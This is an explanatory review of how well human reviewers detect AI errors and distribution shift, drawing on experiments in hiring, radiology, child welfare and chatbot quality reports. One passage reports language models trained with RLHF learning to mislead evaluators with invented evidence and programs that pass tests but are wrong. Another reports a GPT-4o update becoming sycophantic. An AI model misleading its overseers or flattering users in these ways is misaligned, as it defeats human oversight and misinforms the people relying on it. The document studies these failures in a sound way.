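| Share of outputs that are bad (e) | Best criterion | Share of bad outputs she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 82% |
| 30% | 0.47 | 67% |
| 10% | 1.22 | 38% |
| 5% | 1.63 | 23% |
| 1% | 2.54 | 5% |

The reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones equally well in every row. She catches fewer bad ones only because she has adapted to how rare they are, which would be right if a miss and a false alarm were equally serious. If a miss is much worse, as it would be with a cancer, the employer has to persuade her to accept many false alarms.

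The same arithmetic limits what an employer can learn from laboratory results. Researchers need enough errors or cases of disease to count, so they make them more common in the test than they are at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one cancer for every healthy case, whereas a screening programme finds very few cancers. A reviewer may catch a much larger share of the bad cases when they make up half the test set than when they are rare at work.

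Reviewers also miss errors because they get tired or bored. Psychologists call the decline in attention during a long watch the vigilance decrement. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that overseeing highly reliable systems by looking for errors after the fact fails because of this decline and because people become complacent. The decline is a greater concern for a radiologist who signs off one pre-read scan after another than for the hiring manager, who checks only ten scores a week.

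Reviewers can also have too much to do. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth contrasts the boredom of approving good outputs with the strain of verifying difficult ones. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who use AI, in which a high degree of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. The researchers say this fatigue leads to more errors. Employers need to know why a reviewer is missing errors, because shorter shifts might help if she is exhausted, but not if she requires strong evidence before flagging an error because errors are rare.

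### Wrong answers that look right

A consultant surgeon interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that a junior doctor's error usually shows in a missed examination or an uncertain voice, but an AI system may give a wrong answer confidently. Seventeen of the 22 clinicians in that study raised this worry. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

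An experiment outside medicine, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), came close to testing this question. It compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will approve, and then adjust the language model to produce outputs that score well. Because the method rewards whatever people approve of, it may reward wrong answers that they mistake for correct ones.

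The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage and could consult the passage. They also hired ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run it. The training barely improved the models' accuracy. The table shows how often the evaluators withheld approval from wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
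|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

Training the model changed its outputs in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and its wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, it argued consistently, invented more convincing evidence, and wrote tangled programs that passed all the students' tests but were wrong. The evaluators didn't spend less time checking these later outputs. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds against 540.

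In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute what caused this. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model wasn't given the passages at all. A model trained this way can't learn which answers are correct, but it can learn to make its answers convincing. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

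They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that the underlying risk is plausible. Their objection weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but the evaluators' results still show how people cope with wrong answers that training has made persuasive. Those models date from 2023 and had about 7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the students Jones and colleagues tested in 2026 did little better against a newer model, rejecting only 43% of its wrong answers in their first conversation with it.

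### Does a better display help?

If reviewers miss errors because nothing draws their attention to them, a different display might help. Researchers in Göttingen and Dresden used signal detection theory to test this on a task close to the hiring example. Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, asked participants, mostly students, to imagine that they worked in human resources. An AI system had extracted information from applicants' CVs, and the participants accepted each item or marked it as incorrect. The researchers analysed the results of 187 people in eight groups, which differed in three respects:

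- How accurate the AI was. The researchers predicted that people would check a more accurate system less well, because its mistakes would be harder to pick out and people would be inclined to accept its results.
- Whether the display showed how the AI had reached its result, for instance by highlighting in colour where in the CV an item came from. They expected this to help.
- How much the participants had to check at once. They expected smaller portions to help.

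*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports two further online experiments. The first varied the information that participants received before the task, and the second varied the display they saw during it. Both changes affected how well people detected errors.

In these experiments, the CV contained the correct answer, so a highlight could show people where it was. In the study of hospital clinicians, the heatmaps marked part of an X-ray, which clinicians still had to interpret. That may be why highlighting the evidence is more promising for catching copying errors than for catching wrong diagnoses.

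Showing reviewers how confident the AI is may also lead them to miss errors. The Radiological Society of North America says that showing the probability of each AI output is one way to counter automation bias. This would help radiologists concentrate on doubtful cases, but the fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident. If radiologists did the same, they would give the AI's most confident mistakes the least scrutiny.

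### The call workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can correct bad outputs on the job comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that displayed a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the score for risk of removal was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

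For a time, some displayed scores were wrong, largely because the live database queries returned zeros where the records held other values. Most scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

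The workers paid attention to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the calls whose correct score put them in the group that needed approval, up from 58% before. But when the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. They also investigated the calls that belonged in the highest-risk group at about the same rate whatever the tool displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

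The workers corrected scores that were too high less consistently. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked as needing approval to drop, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit, so the workers may have wanted more evidence before dropping a call.

The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the workers had judged well. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families. These outcomes are a better test of the workers' judgment than agreement with the recalculated score, which is only a prediction, but they don't cover families whom nobody investigated.

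These workers had several advantages over the radiologists in the mammography experiment. A radiologist who disagreed with the suggestion had only her own reading of the image to go on. The call workers had information from the call itself, which the model didn't use, and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which held the correct values even when the tool had read them as zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they had the authority to disagree with it.

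De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which of these advantages mattered most, because they were analysing past decisions. They also asked whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

However, the workers may not have known that any score was wrong. Someone who paid little attention to the score and judged the call on its merits would have made the same corrections. The fault was discovered only some time after the tool went into use. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the values behind each score, although they might also have trusted those values and stopped consulting the records. A workforce can therefore make up for many bad outputs individually without noticing that the system is broken.

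### What it takes to check one output well

The factor with the strongest real-world evidence is independent information. The scoring module in the hiring example works from a transcript, so a manager who listens to the recording can catch errors that the module could not detect. If she reads only the transcript, its errors can mislead her too.

Relevant expertise helps a reviewer use that information, as the radiologists' results show, but she can lose that expertise. Hallsworth warns that people who supervise automated systems gradually lose the skill to take over from them. An employer who wants managers to keep catching bad scores may have to let them assess some applicants without a score.

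Checking also takes time. The correct answers in the reading task came from three to five people who had no time limit, so the errors could be found, but readers who had three minutes missed most of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so it is unknown how many errors readers would have caught in ten minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on decision aids.

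Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer should prevent anchoring, but it didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, who often abandoned their own opinions after seeing the machine's. Recording a verdict first may work better if disagreements go to a colleague, so that the reviewer doesn't have to decide alone whether she or the system is wrong.

A reviewer can learn from feedback whether to doubt the system or her own judgment. Without feedback, the students in the last experiment by Jones and colleagues relied on a misleading model about as much as on a helpful one. Hiring managers get feedback mainly about the people they hire, so they are likely to find errors in the system's high scores long before they find errors in its low ones.

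## Do people notice when a system meets data unlike its training data?

Researchers planted most of the errors in the experiments above, and a software fault caused the wrong scores in Allegheny County. Distribution shift, in which a system meets data unlike its training data, can make the system less accurate while its program, settings and training stay the same, so a reviewer who checks the software for a fault won't find one.

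### How accuracy falls when the model stays the same

Suppose the interview-scoring system is right about 95% of applicants whose first language is English (group A) and 80% of all other applicants (group B), whose answers it transcribes less well. At first, one applicant in ten belongs to group B. If w is group B's share of applicants, the system's overall accuracy is

0.95(1 − w) + 0.80w,

or 93.5%. Then the employer opens an office abroad, and group B grows to 40% of applicants. Overall accuracy is now 89%. The system is exactly as good for each group as it was before, and the manager has met applicants from both groups, so no single case looks new to her.

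A different shift can reduce accuracy within a single group. Suppose the system starts out 95% accurate for everyone and group B stays at 10% of applicants. Group B's members then start recording their answers with an app that compresses the sound in a way the transcription module handles badly, and accuracy for them falls to 80%. Overall accuracy drops only from 95% to 93.5%.

| | Group B grows: before | After | Group B's recordings change: before | After |
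|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of applicants | 10% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy for group A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy for group B | 80% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 89% | 95% | 93.5% |
| Gap between the groups | 15 points | 15 points | none | 15 points |

The change in the recordings, not the growth of group B, made the system less fair by the measure of equal accuracy. An employer who watches only overall accuracy would worry more about the growth of group B.

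The manager could detect the change in the mix of applicants from far fewer cases than the fall from 93.5% to 89%. By the same test as before, with the old rate known, she would need to score about 221 outputs against the ground truth to detect the fall, which would take 22 weeks at ten cases a week. If she tallied which group each applicant belonged to, 13 applicants would be enough to show that the mix had changed. Four or more of the 13 would come from group B only 3% of the time under the old mix, but 83% of the time under the new one.

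She would need about 1,424 scored outputs, or nearly three years, to detect the fall in overall accuracy from 95% to 93.5%. In group B alone, where the error rate has risen from 5% to 20%, she would need 27 scored outputs. She sees about one applicant from that group a week, so she could detect the rise in about six months.

Both shortcuts depend on knowing how to sort the cases. The manager might think to sort by first language, if she can legally record it, but she is unlikely to sort by recording app.

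### Which shifts can a person see?

People can notice some shifts from a single case, such as a blurred scan or an applicant who speaks a dialect that the manager has never heard on these recordings. They have their clearest advantage over a model when the input is plainly the wrong kind of thing. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) gave photographs of faces to a model that classifies skin lesions. The model labelled every one as a vascular lesion, a mistake that anyone looking at the photographs could have caught.

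The same researchers also tested health models on the kind of data each model was built to handle, but from other devices or settings.

| Model | Accuracy on data like its training data | Accuracy on similar data from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, from images | 92% | 74% |
| Lung sounds, from audio | 79% | 2% |
| Parkinson's disease, from movement | 82% | 27% |

These figures have limitations. The second set of skin images had labels for only two categories, while the model chose among seven, so part of that drop may come from matching the labels. The movement data came from healthy people imitating patients. With four possible answers, random guessing would get 25% of the lung sounds right, so a score of 2% suggests a systematic mismatch rather than a few harder recordings. Even so, the results show why people can't judge the size of a problem by how strange the input looks.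 Both sets of skin images show lesions, so a layperson would have little reason to trust the model less on one than on the other.

Other shifts are visible only to someone who knows the setting. If a clinic starts sending patients for scans earlier, when their disease is milder, each scan may look ordinary. A nurse who has heard about the new policy can expect problems with the AI system, but a radiologist reading the scans in another city has no reason to.

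In the best-known case, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in April 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital. This changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model relied on, so the alert was going off for the wrong patients. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) describe the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* and argue that clinicians should learn to watch for such shifts. Clinicians are often the first to know about a new device, a different group of patients or a change in how colleagues work.

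The argument is sensible, but the case is weak evidence that clinicians can do this routinely. Everyone in the hospital knew about the pandemic, and needless alerts are hard to ignore. The hospital also had a committee responsible for its clinical AI, which could act on the problem. If a less obvious change had made the alert miss patients instead, staff would have had much less to notice.

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar episode from online moderation. The researchers deployed a model that reported toxic comments on a Reddit forum, and the forum's moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless ones. The moderators were well placed to judge, since they decided what was acceptable on their forum and saw every false report. Toxic comments that the model missed would not have come to their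 attention in the same way. The paper mentions the episode only in passing and gives no figures. It shows that people noticed the model was a poor fit for the forum, but it is not evidence that they noticed a decline.

Reviewers can't see the remaining shifts in any single case, however well they know the setting. Examples are the growing share of group B and a database field recoded so that zero means "unknown" instead of "none". The call workers in Allegheny County couldn't see their tool's false zeros either.

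A change in the link between inputs and outcomes is even harder to notice. Suppose a job comes to involve more work with customers, and quiet people who used to do well in it now struggle. Quiet applicants' recordings still look just like last year's, so nobody can discover the change by studying them. It will appear only in how the people hired this year perform.

### Do people rely less on a system when the data are unfamiliar?

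*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which, according to Lai and colleagues' summary, people relied on a model more when the data was unlike its training data, even though it performed worse on that data. If they had noticed the difference, they should have relied on the model less.

One plausible explanation is that unfamiliar cases make people doubt themselves as well. Suppose the hiring manager believes she is right 85% of the time and the system 80% of the time, so she trusts her own judgment when they disagree. Then applicants start to arrive from a country whose schools and employers she doesn't know. She notices this and lowers her estimate of her own accuracy to 65%. If she leaves her estimate of the system at 80%, she will now defer to it, which is a mistake if its real accuracy on these applicants has fallen to 60%.

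An advertised accuracy figure makes that mistake easier. The figure comes from test data, and He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, point out that it can't faithfully reflect how trustworthy the system is on a different kind of data. In the speed-dating experiments, Yin and colleagues found that the advertised figure mattered less once people saw how the model had actually performed. But when the cases change, a reviewer often has no such results for the new ones.

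When people don't know how accurate a model is, they look for other clues. Lu and Yin (2021) studied these in three randomised experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. One clue is whether the model agrees with people on cases where they feel confident. He and colleagues note that this agreement significantly affects how much people rely on a model whose accuracy they don't know.

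This is a reasonable way to judge a new adviser, but it works poorly under distribution shift. The manager probably feels most confident about the kinds of applicant she has seen for years, and the system is likely to do well on them too because it learned from similar people. When she and the system agree on those applicants, she learns little about how it performs on new kinds.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argue in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that earlier experiments tested AI under the conditions that suit it best. Researchers usually split one set of data at random, train the model on one part and test people and the model on the other, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Under those conditions, people with AI help seldom do better than the AI alone.

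They therefore ran large randomised experiments with familiar and unfamiliar cases on three tasks, including predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and identifying a person's profession. They found a clear difference between the two types of case. According to Lai and colleagues, they suggested that people and AI together are more likely to beat the AI alone on unfamiliar cases, because the AI performs worse on them.

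That doesn't mean people had noticed the drop. Take someone who is right 65% of the time alone and who, whenever she disagrees with the AI on a yes-or-no question, tosses a coin to decide whose answer to use. Her accuracy with the AI's help is then halfway between her own and the AI's:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 65% | 75% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar cases | 65% | 60% | 62.5% |

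A person can do better than the AI on unfamiliar cases even if she treats its advice the same way as before and would have done better without it. To find out whether people notice a shift, researchers therefore have to measure how much more often people reject wrong advice on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, and whether they also reject more correct advice.

Liu and colleagues also let some participants explore the AI's explanations interactively. These participants found the AI's help more useful, but they performed little better, and the explanations may have reinforced their own biases.

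### Can a warning tell people when to doubt the system?

If people can't see a shift themselves, a program might be able to alert them to it by comparing each new input with the training data and estimating how unusual it is. Park and colleagues turned that estimate into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. They set the scale so that about 95% of familiar inputs would score 90 or above, and inputs further from the training data would score lower.

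They then showed the score to 192 people recruited online who were not medical experts. Each person saw 24 invented scenarios in which a health app had examined a skin image, a lung sound or a movement recording. The scenarios covered every combination of the three kinds of data, a positive or negative diagnosis, familiar or unfamiliar input, and a display with or without the score. Participants always read that the model was 90% accurate. They said how much they trusted each result and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

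The score changed both answers in the right direction. People trusted high-scoring results more and low-scoring results less than they did without a score. The table gives the effect size as r, which runs from 0 for no difference to 1.

| | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to decide |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Familiar inputs, high scores | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, low scores | 0.32 | 0.16 |
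| Images | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Sounds | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Movement | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The row on low scores matters most for monitoring, because a low score is the warning. Low scores had a smaller effect than high scores, so the display reassured people more effectively than it made them doubtful. The effect on what people said they would do was about half the effect on what they said they felt. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these were hypothetical decisions about other people's data, with nothing at stake.

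Participants may also have learned what sort of input the model could handle. After each set of scenarios, they picked which of five new examples they thought would get high scores. Park and colleagues compared their picks with the right ones using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. Someone who picked the three right examples and one wrong one would score 0.75. The average was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement recordings. But the researchers tested participants only after they had seen the model's scores, so some might have been able to pick well from the start by using common sense.

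The bigger problem is that the program behind the warning can miss most unfamiliar images. Faces and other plainly unsuitable images were easy to detect. But on skin images from another source, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, and the two better methods detected only 10% and 26% of these images as unfamiliar when set to pass 95% of familiar ones. With the method that detected 10%, about 90% of the images from the other source would carry a score of 90 or more. Even if the model was wrong about every image that method detected, it would be right about only 82% of the rest.

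A user could easily read "confidence 90" as a 90% chance that the diagnosis is right, when it means that the image resembles the training images. She would get a strong but unnecessary warning about a photograph of a face, and usually no warning about a skin image from an unfamiliar camera. Park and colleagues didn't show people misleading scores, and they suggest that a future study should assign scores at random to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the input.

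People may also disregard a warning that is correct. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, found that people trusted wrong recommendations even when they had information that the system wasn't confident. Four types of information about the system all increased people's trust in its recommendations. A display meant to help people doubt a system can therefore increase their trust in it simply by giving them more information.

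### Can people learn to expect a shift?

Another approach is to teach people how such systems fail. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022), Chiang and Yin gave laypeople short tutorials on machine learning before they made decisions with a model's help, on data both like and unlike its training data. After an interactive tutorial about the particular model, people who were good at the task relied on the model less when they could outperform it. The tutorials made no difference to people who were bad at the task.

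A tutorial can tell the manager that the system may be wrong about applicants unlike those it learned from. But she still needs to be able to judge those applicants herself, because otherwise she has nothing better to use than its scores.

He and colleagues tried a more practical lesson with 234 participants, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone first judged each review alone, then saw the AI's verdict, with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and made a final decision. Some also did a "debugging" exercise, in which they examined eight reviews, corrected the AI's highlights, said whether its verdict was right, and immediately learned the answer. The AI was wrong about half of the eight.

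This practice did not help people estimate the AI's accuracy or rely on it more appropriately, although the researchers had expected it to do both. People who had seen the AI's weaknesses early underestimated its accuracy and relied on it less.

The lesson seems to have moved people's criterion without improving their sensitivity. So if managers reported more problems after a similar course on distribution shift, that alone wouldn't show the course had worked. But the experiment did not compare familiar with unfamiliar data, so a lesson on recognising particular kinds of unfamiliar case could do better.

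Lai and colleagues had more success with a different task. They had 240 online workers act as forum moderators and try to find out where a model could be trusted, rather than judge one output at a time. The workers searched for a keyword, looked at how the model had handled comments containing it, and decided whether to let the model act on such comments. Some worked with a model trained on data from the same community, and others with a model trained on different data.

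The workers' rules raised the precision of both models, meaning the share of reported comments that really were toxic. With the model that suited the community, the combination also did better than keyword rules that people wrote without any model. The workers found places where the poorly fitting model did better, but the moderators would still have been better off using keyword rules alone.

Together, the two results suggest that people can learn something about a model's limits when they see many of its outputs side by side, sorted by type. Searching comments by keyword, much like sorting applicants by group, gathers the cases where errors are concentrated. A hiring manager who sees ten unsorted applicants a week doesn't have that advantage. Even the online workers only had to find out where the model worked, not whether it had become worse.

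### Do people stay accurate where models fail?

Many proposals for safe AI hand unfamiliar cases to people. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a system in which a detector compares each new case with the training data and sends it to a person if it looks too different. The model is unreliable on such cases, and so is the program that normally predicts whether the model or the person will do better. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, propose measuring how far the model's output is from its typical output for the same answer. They accept a prediction only if this distance is smaller than for any known mistake, and leave the rest to people.

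Both designs give people good reasons to doubt the model, but those reasons don't show that the person's own answer will be right. This hardly matters for Sikar and colleagues' test tasks, because most people can easily identify handwritten digits and photographs of ten everyday categories such as cats and trucks.

Experiments on ordinary photographs support the idea that people cope better than models with new data. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar and colleagues, 2020) compared image classifiers with five trained people on two test sets. One came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the other was a newer set that other researchers had built to resemble it. The people were equally accurate on both, but every model was less accurate on the newer set. Those models date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of their drop in accuracy is weak evidence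 about current systems.

The people in that experiment had been looking at everyday objects all their lives, so a slightly different set of photographs was not meaningfully new to them. Many reviewers lack that kind of experience. A doctor facing a new disease in early 2020 had none, and neither does a hiring manager who has never met anyone with a particular foreign qualification. In these cases, the data may be as new to the reviewer as it is to the model.

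Even a reviewer who stays accurate is useful only if her mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose she and the model separately judge 100 unfamiliar yes-or-no cases, and each gets 20 wrong.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that both get wrong | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Model's mistakes that the reviewer gets right | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Cases on which they agree | 68 | 80 | 100 |

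The reviewer's accuracy is 80% in every column, but the number of the model's mistakes she could correct ranges from 0 to 16. She and the model are likely to make the same mistakes if they rely on the same misleading sign. For instance, the manager and the system might both treat a hesitant answer as a lack of knowledge when the applicant is hesitating because they are speaking a second language.

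The bottom row shows how this can get worse. The reviewer may judge the system by how often it agrees with her, as participants in Lu and Yin's experiments did on cases they felt sure of. She would then trust it most when she and the system make all the same mistakes and she can correct none of them.

How closely a person's judgments match a model's can also change from one kind of case to another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on two collections of prediction questions. The researchers combined an expert's signal, φ_H, and a model's, φ_AI, in one estimate:

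estimate = β₀ + β₁φ_H + β₂φ_AI.

They chose the weights, β₁ and β₂, on some topics and then applied them to a topic they had left out. On some topics, the combination lost little or no accuracy. For questions about prices, the error was smaller with weights from other topics than with weights from price questions, perhaps because the other topics supplied more data. On other topics the loss was larger, sometimes alongside a large change in Cov(φ_H, φ_AI)/Var(φ_AI), which measures how much the expert's signal moves with the model's.

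An employer's rule such as "follow the manager when she disagrees strongly" may therefore work for engineers and fail for sales staff. A division of labour that has worked well for one kind of case may not suit another.

In the heart-sound experiment, the AI's advice got worse while the physicians' own first verdicts stayed as accurate as before, which is what the fallback role requires. But the physicians came to doubt themselves. A person who still gets the right answers can be a poor monitor if she doesn't know to trust her own judgment over the system's.

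### When the fairness test comes from another hospital

A system can also become unfair just by being used at a new site. Suppose a diagnostic model is correct on 95% of good scans and 75% of poor ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. At the hospital that tested it, 10% of scans in each group were poor, so the model was 93% accurate for both groups. A second hospital buys the model because of that result. Most of its group B patients attend clinics with old scanners, and half of group B's scans are poor. The model is still 93% accurate for group A but only 85% accurate for group B.

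Staff at the clinics with old scanners can see that their scans are poor, but they don't notice the eight-point gap because they don't see how well the model does elsewhere. A doctor at the main hospital sees good scans and few mistakes. To detect the gap with the same 5% and 80% figures as before, someone would have to collect about 189 scans from each group and confirm the correct diagnosis for each one.

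Fairness can also fail to carry over to new data in real medical systems. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff et al., 2022) examined models for skin conditions and hospital records. It found that several parts of the data can change together, making real shifts more complicated than researchers often assume. A method that keeps a model fair when only the mix of patients changes may then fail.

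Yang and colleagues (2024) studied the problem on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using images of chests, skin and eyes. They could adjust models to remove most of the gap between groups on the original data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information about patients tended to stay fairer in new settings. A hospital therefore can't choose the fairest model for its own patients just by comparing the fairness results developers report from their own data.

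Sometimes the people affected get a visible sign. Park and colleagues give the example of a skin model trained only on people with pale skin. If the app checks for unfamiliar input, it may reject a good photograph from a user with darker skin. She can see that the photograph is sharp and well lit, so she has reason to suspect the app. A developer who receives many such rejections from one group can find the gap in the training data without waiting for any diagnoses. If the app has no such check, the same user receives a diagnosis and can't tell from her screen whether it is reliable.

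## Are users right when they say a system has got worse?

Chatbot users often complain that a model has become lazier or less clever. Most of them keep no record of its answers, and the experiments above suggest that people without one are poor judges of change. Yet companies have confirmed several such complaints after their own tests had shown nothing wrong. There is also good evidence that people judge an unchanged system more harshly over time. So a complaint may mean that the system has got worse or that the user now expects more of it.

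### Faults that users noticed before the company did

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models. On 5 August, these systems started sending some ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. At first, this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

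Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An ordinary test can also easily miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Of 1,000 test questions, about eight would go to the wrong servers. Even if the model got all eight wrong and would otherwise have got them right, its score would drop by only 0.8 percentage points. On such a test, chance alone typically moves the score of a model that is right 80% of the time by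 more than a point.

In the spring of 2026, users complained about Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read, write and run code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, again confirmed three causes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" in the software around the models, not in the models themselves.

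The company had known about one of these declines in advance. On 4 March, it lowered the default "effort" setting, which affects how long the model reasons, from high to medium, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it accepted that trade-off. The tests had detected the decline, but users disagreed with the company about how much it mattered. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the change a mistake.

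The tests missed the other two. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product did not catch the error.

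On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. The company later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The table shows how long five of the six problems lasted before Anthropic first deployed a fix. Anthropic reversed the sixth, the fault in choosing the next word, on different dates for different models.

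| What went wrong | Period | Days | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 | Worse answers, often in several replies running |
| Output became corrupted | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 | Foreign characters, syntax errors |
| Default effort fell | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Software deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition |
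| Instructions limited length | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 | Worse code |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in a way that made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI later explained that its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its own expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific evaluation that tracked it. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers' impressions.

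It is easier to see in hindsight that a tester's unease was justified. To know how reliable such unease is, a company would have to count how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. The trial also gives reason to be cautious about users' preferences, since people who enjoy being agreed with may prefer a worse answer.

### Why users saw what the tests missed

Users had several advantages over the tests, including that they worked in long, real sessions. The March programming error appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts a new session and runs without a pause would never trigger it.

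Users also had the version that Anthropic sold, while some of its staff used one built for testing new features. Even when staff tested the public version, an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid the error in most sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as customers.

There were also a great many users. If a service handles a million requests a day and a fault affects 0.8% of them, 8,000 requests are affected each day, across every kind of task. Some of those will come from people who know what the answer should have been.

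A single user's experience is less clear. A user whose request had reached a wrong server was likely to reach the same one with the next request, so the server fault affected fewer people than it would have if it had affected requests at random, and those people had more reason to notice it. With a random fault, someone who made 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of encountering it at least once.

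This also helps explain why users contradicted each other. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message routed to the wrong kind of server. The other 70% could truthfully say that this fault had not affected their work.

Pooled reports can reveal a decline that no single user could establish. But pooling depends on people judging the system independently, and users read each other's complaints. A widely shared post might make thousands of people quicker to blame the system on the same day, whether or not it has got worse.

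### What the delay cost

Anthropic couldn't tell from the reports what was wrong. In 2025, the early ones looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the company didn't start investigating until late August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but engineers didn't immediately connect the two. Privacy rules limited which conversations they could read, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

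The same thing happened in 2026, when Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from ordinary complaints or reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a vague, general decline. A software consultant quoted by LeadDev noted that roughly seven weeks passed between the first change and the published explanation.

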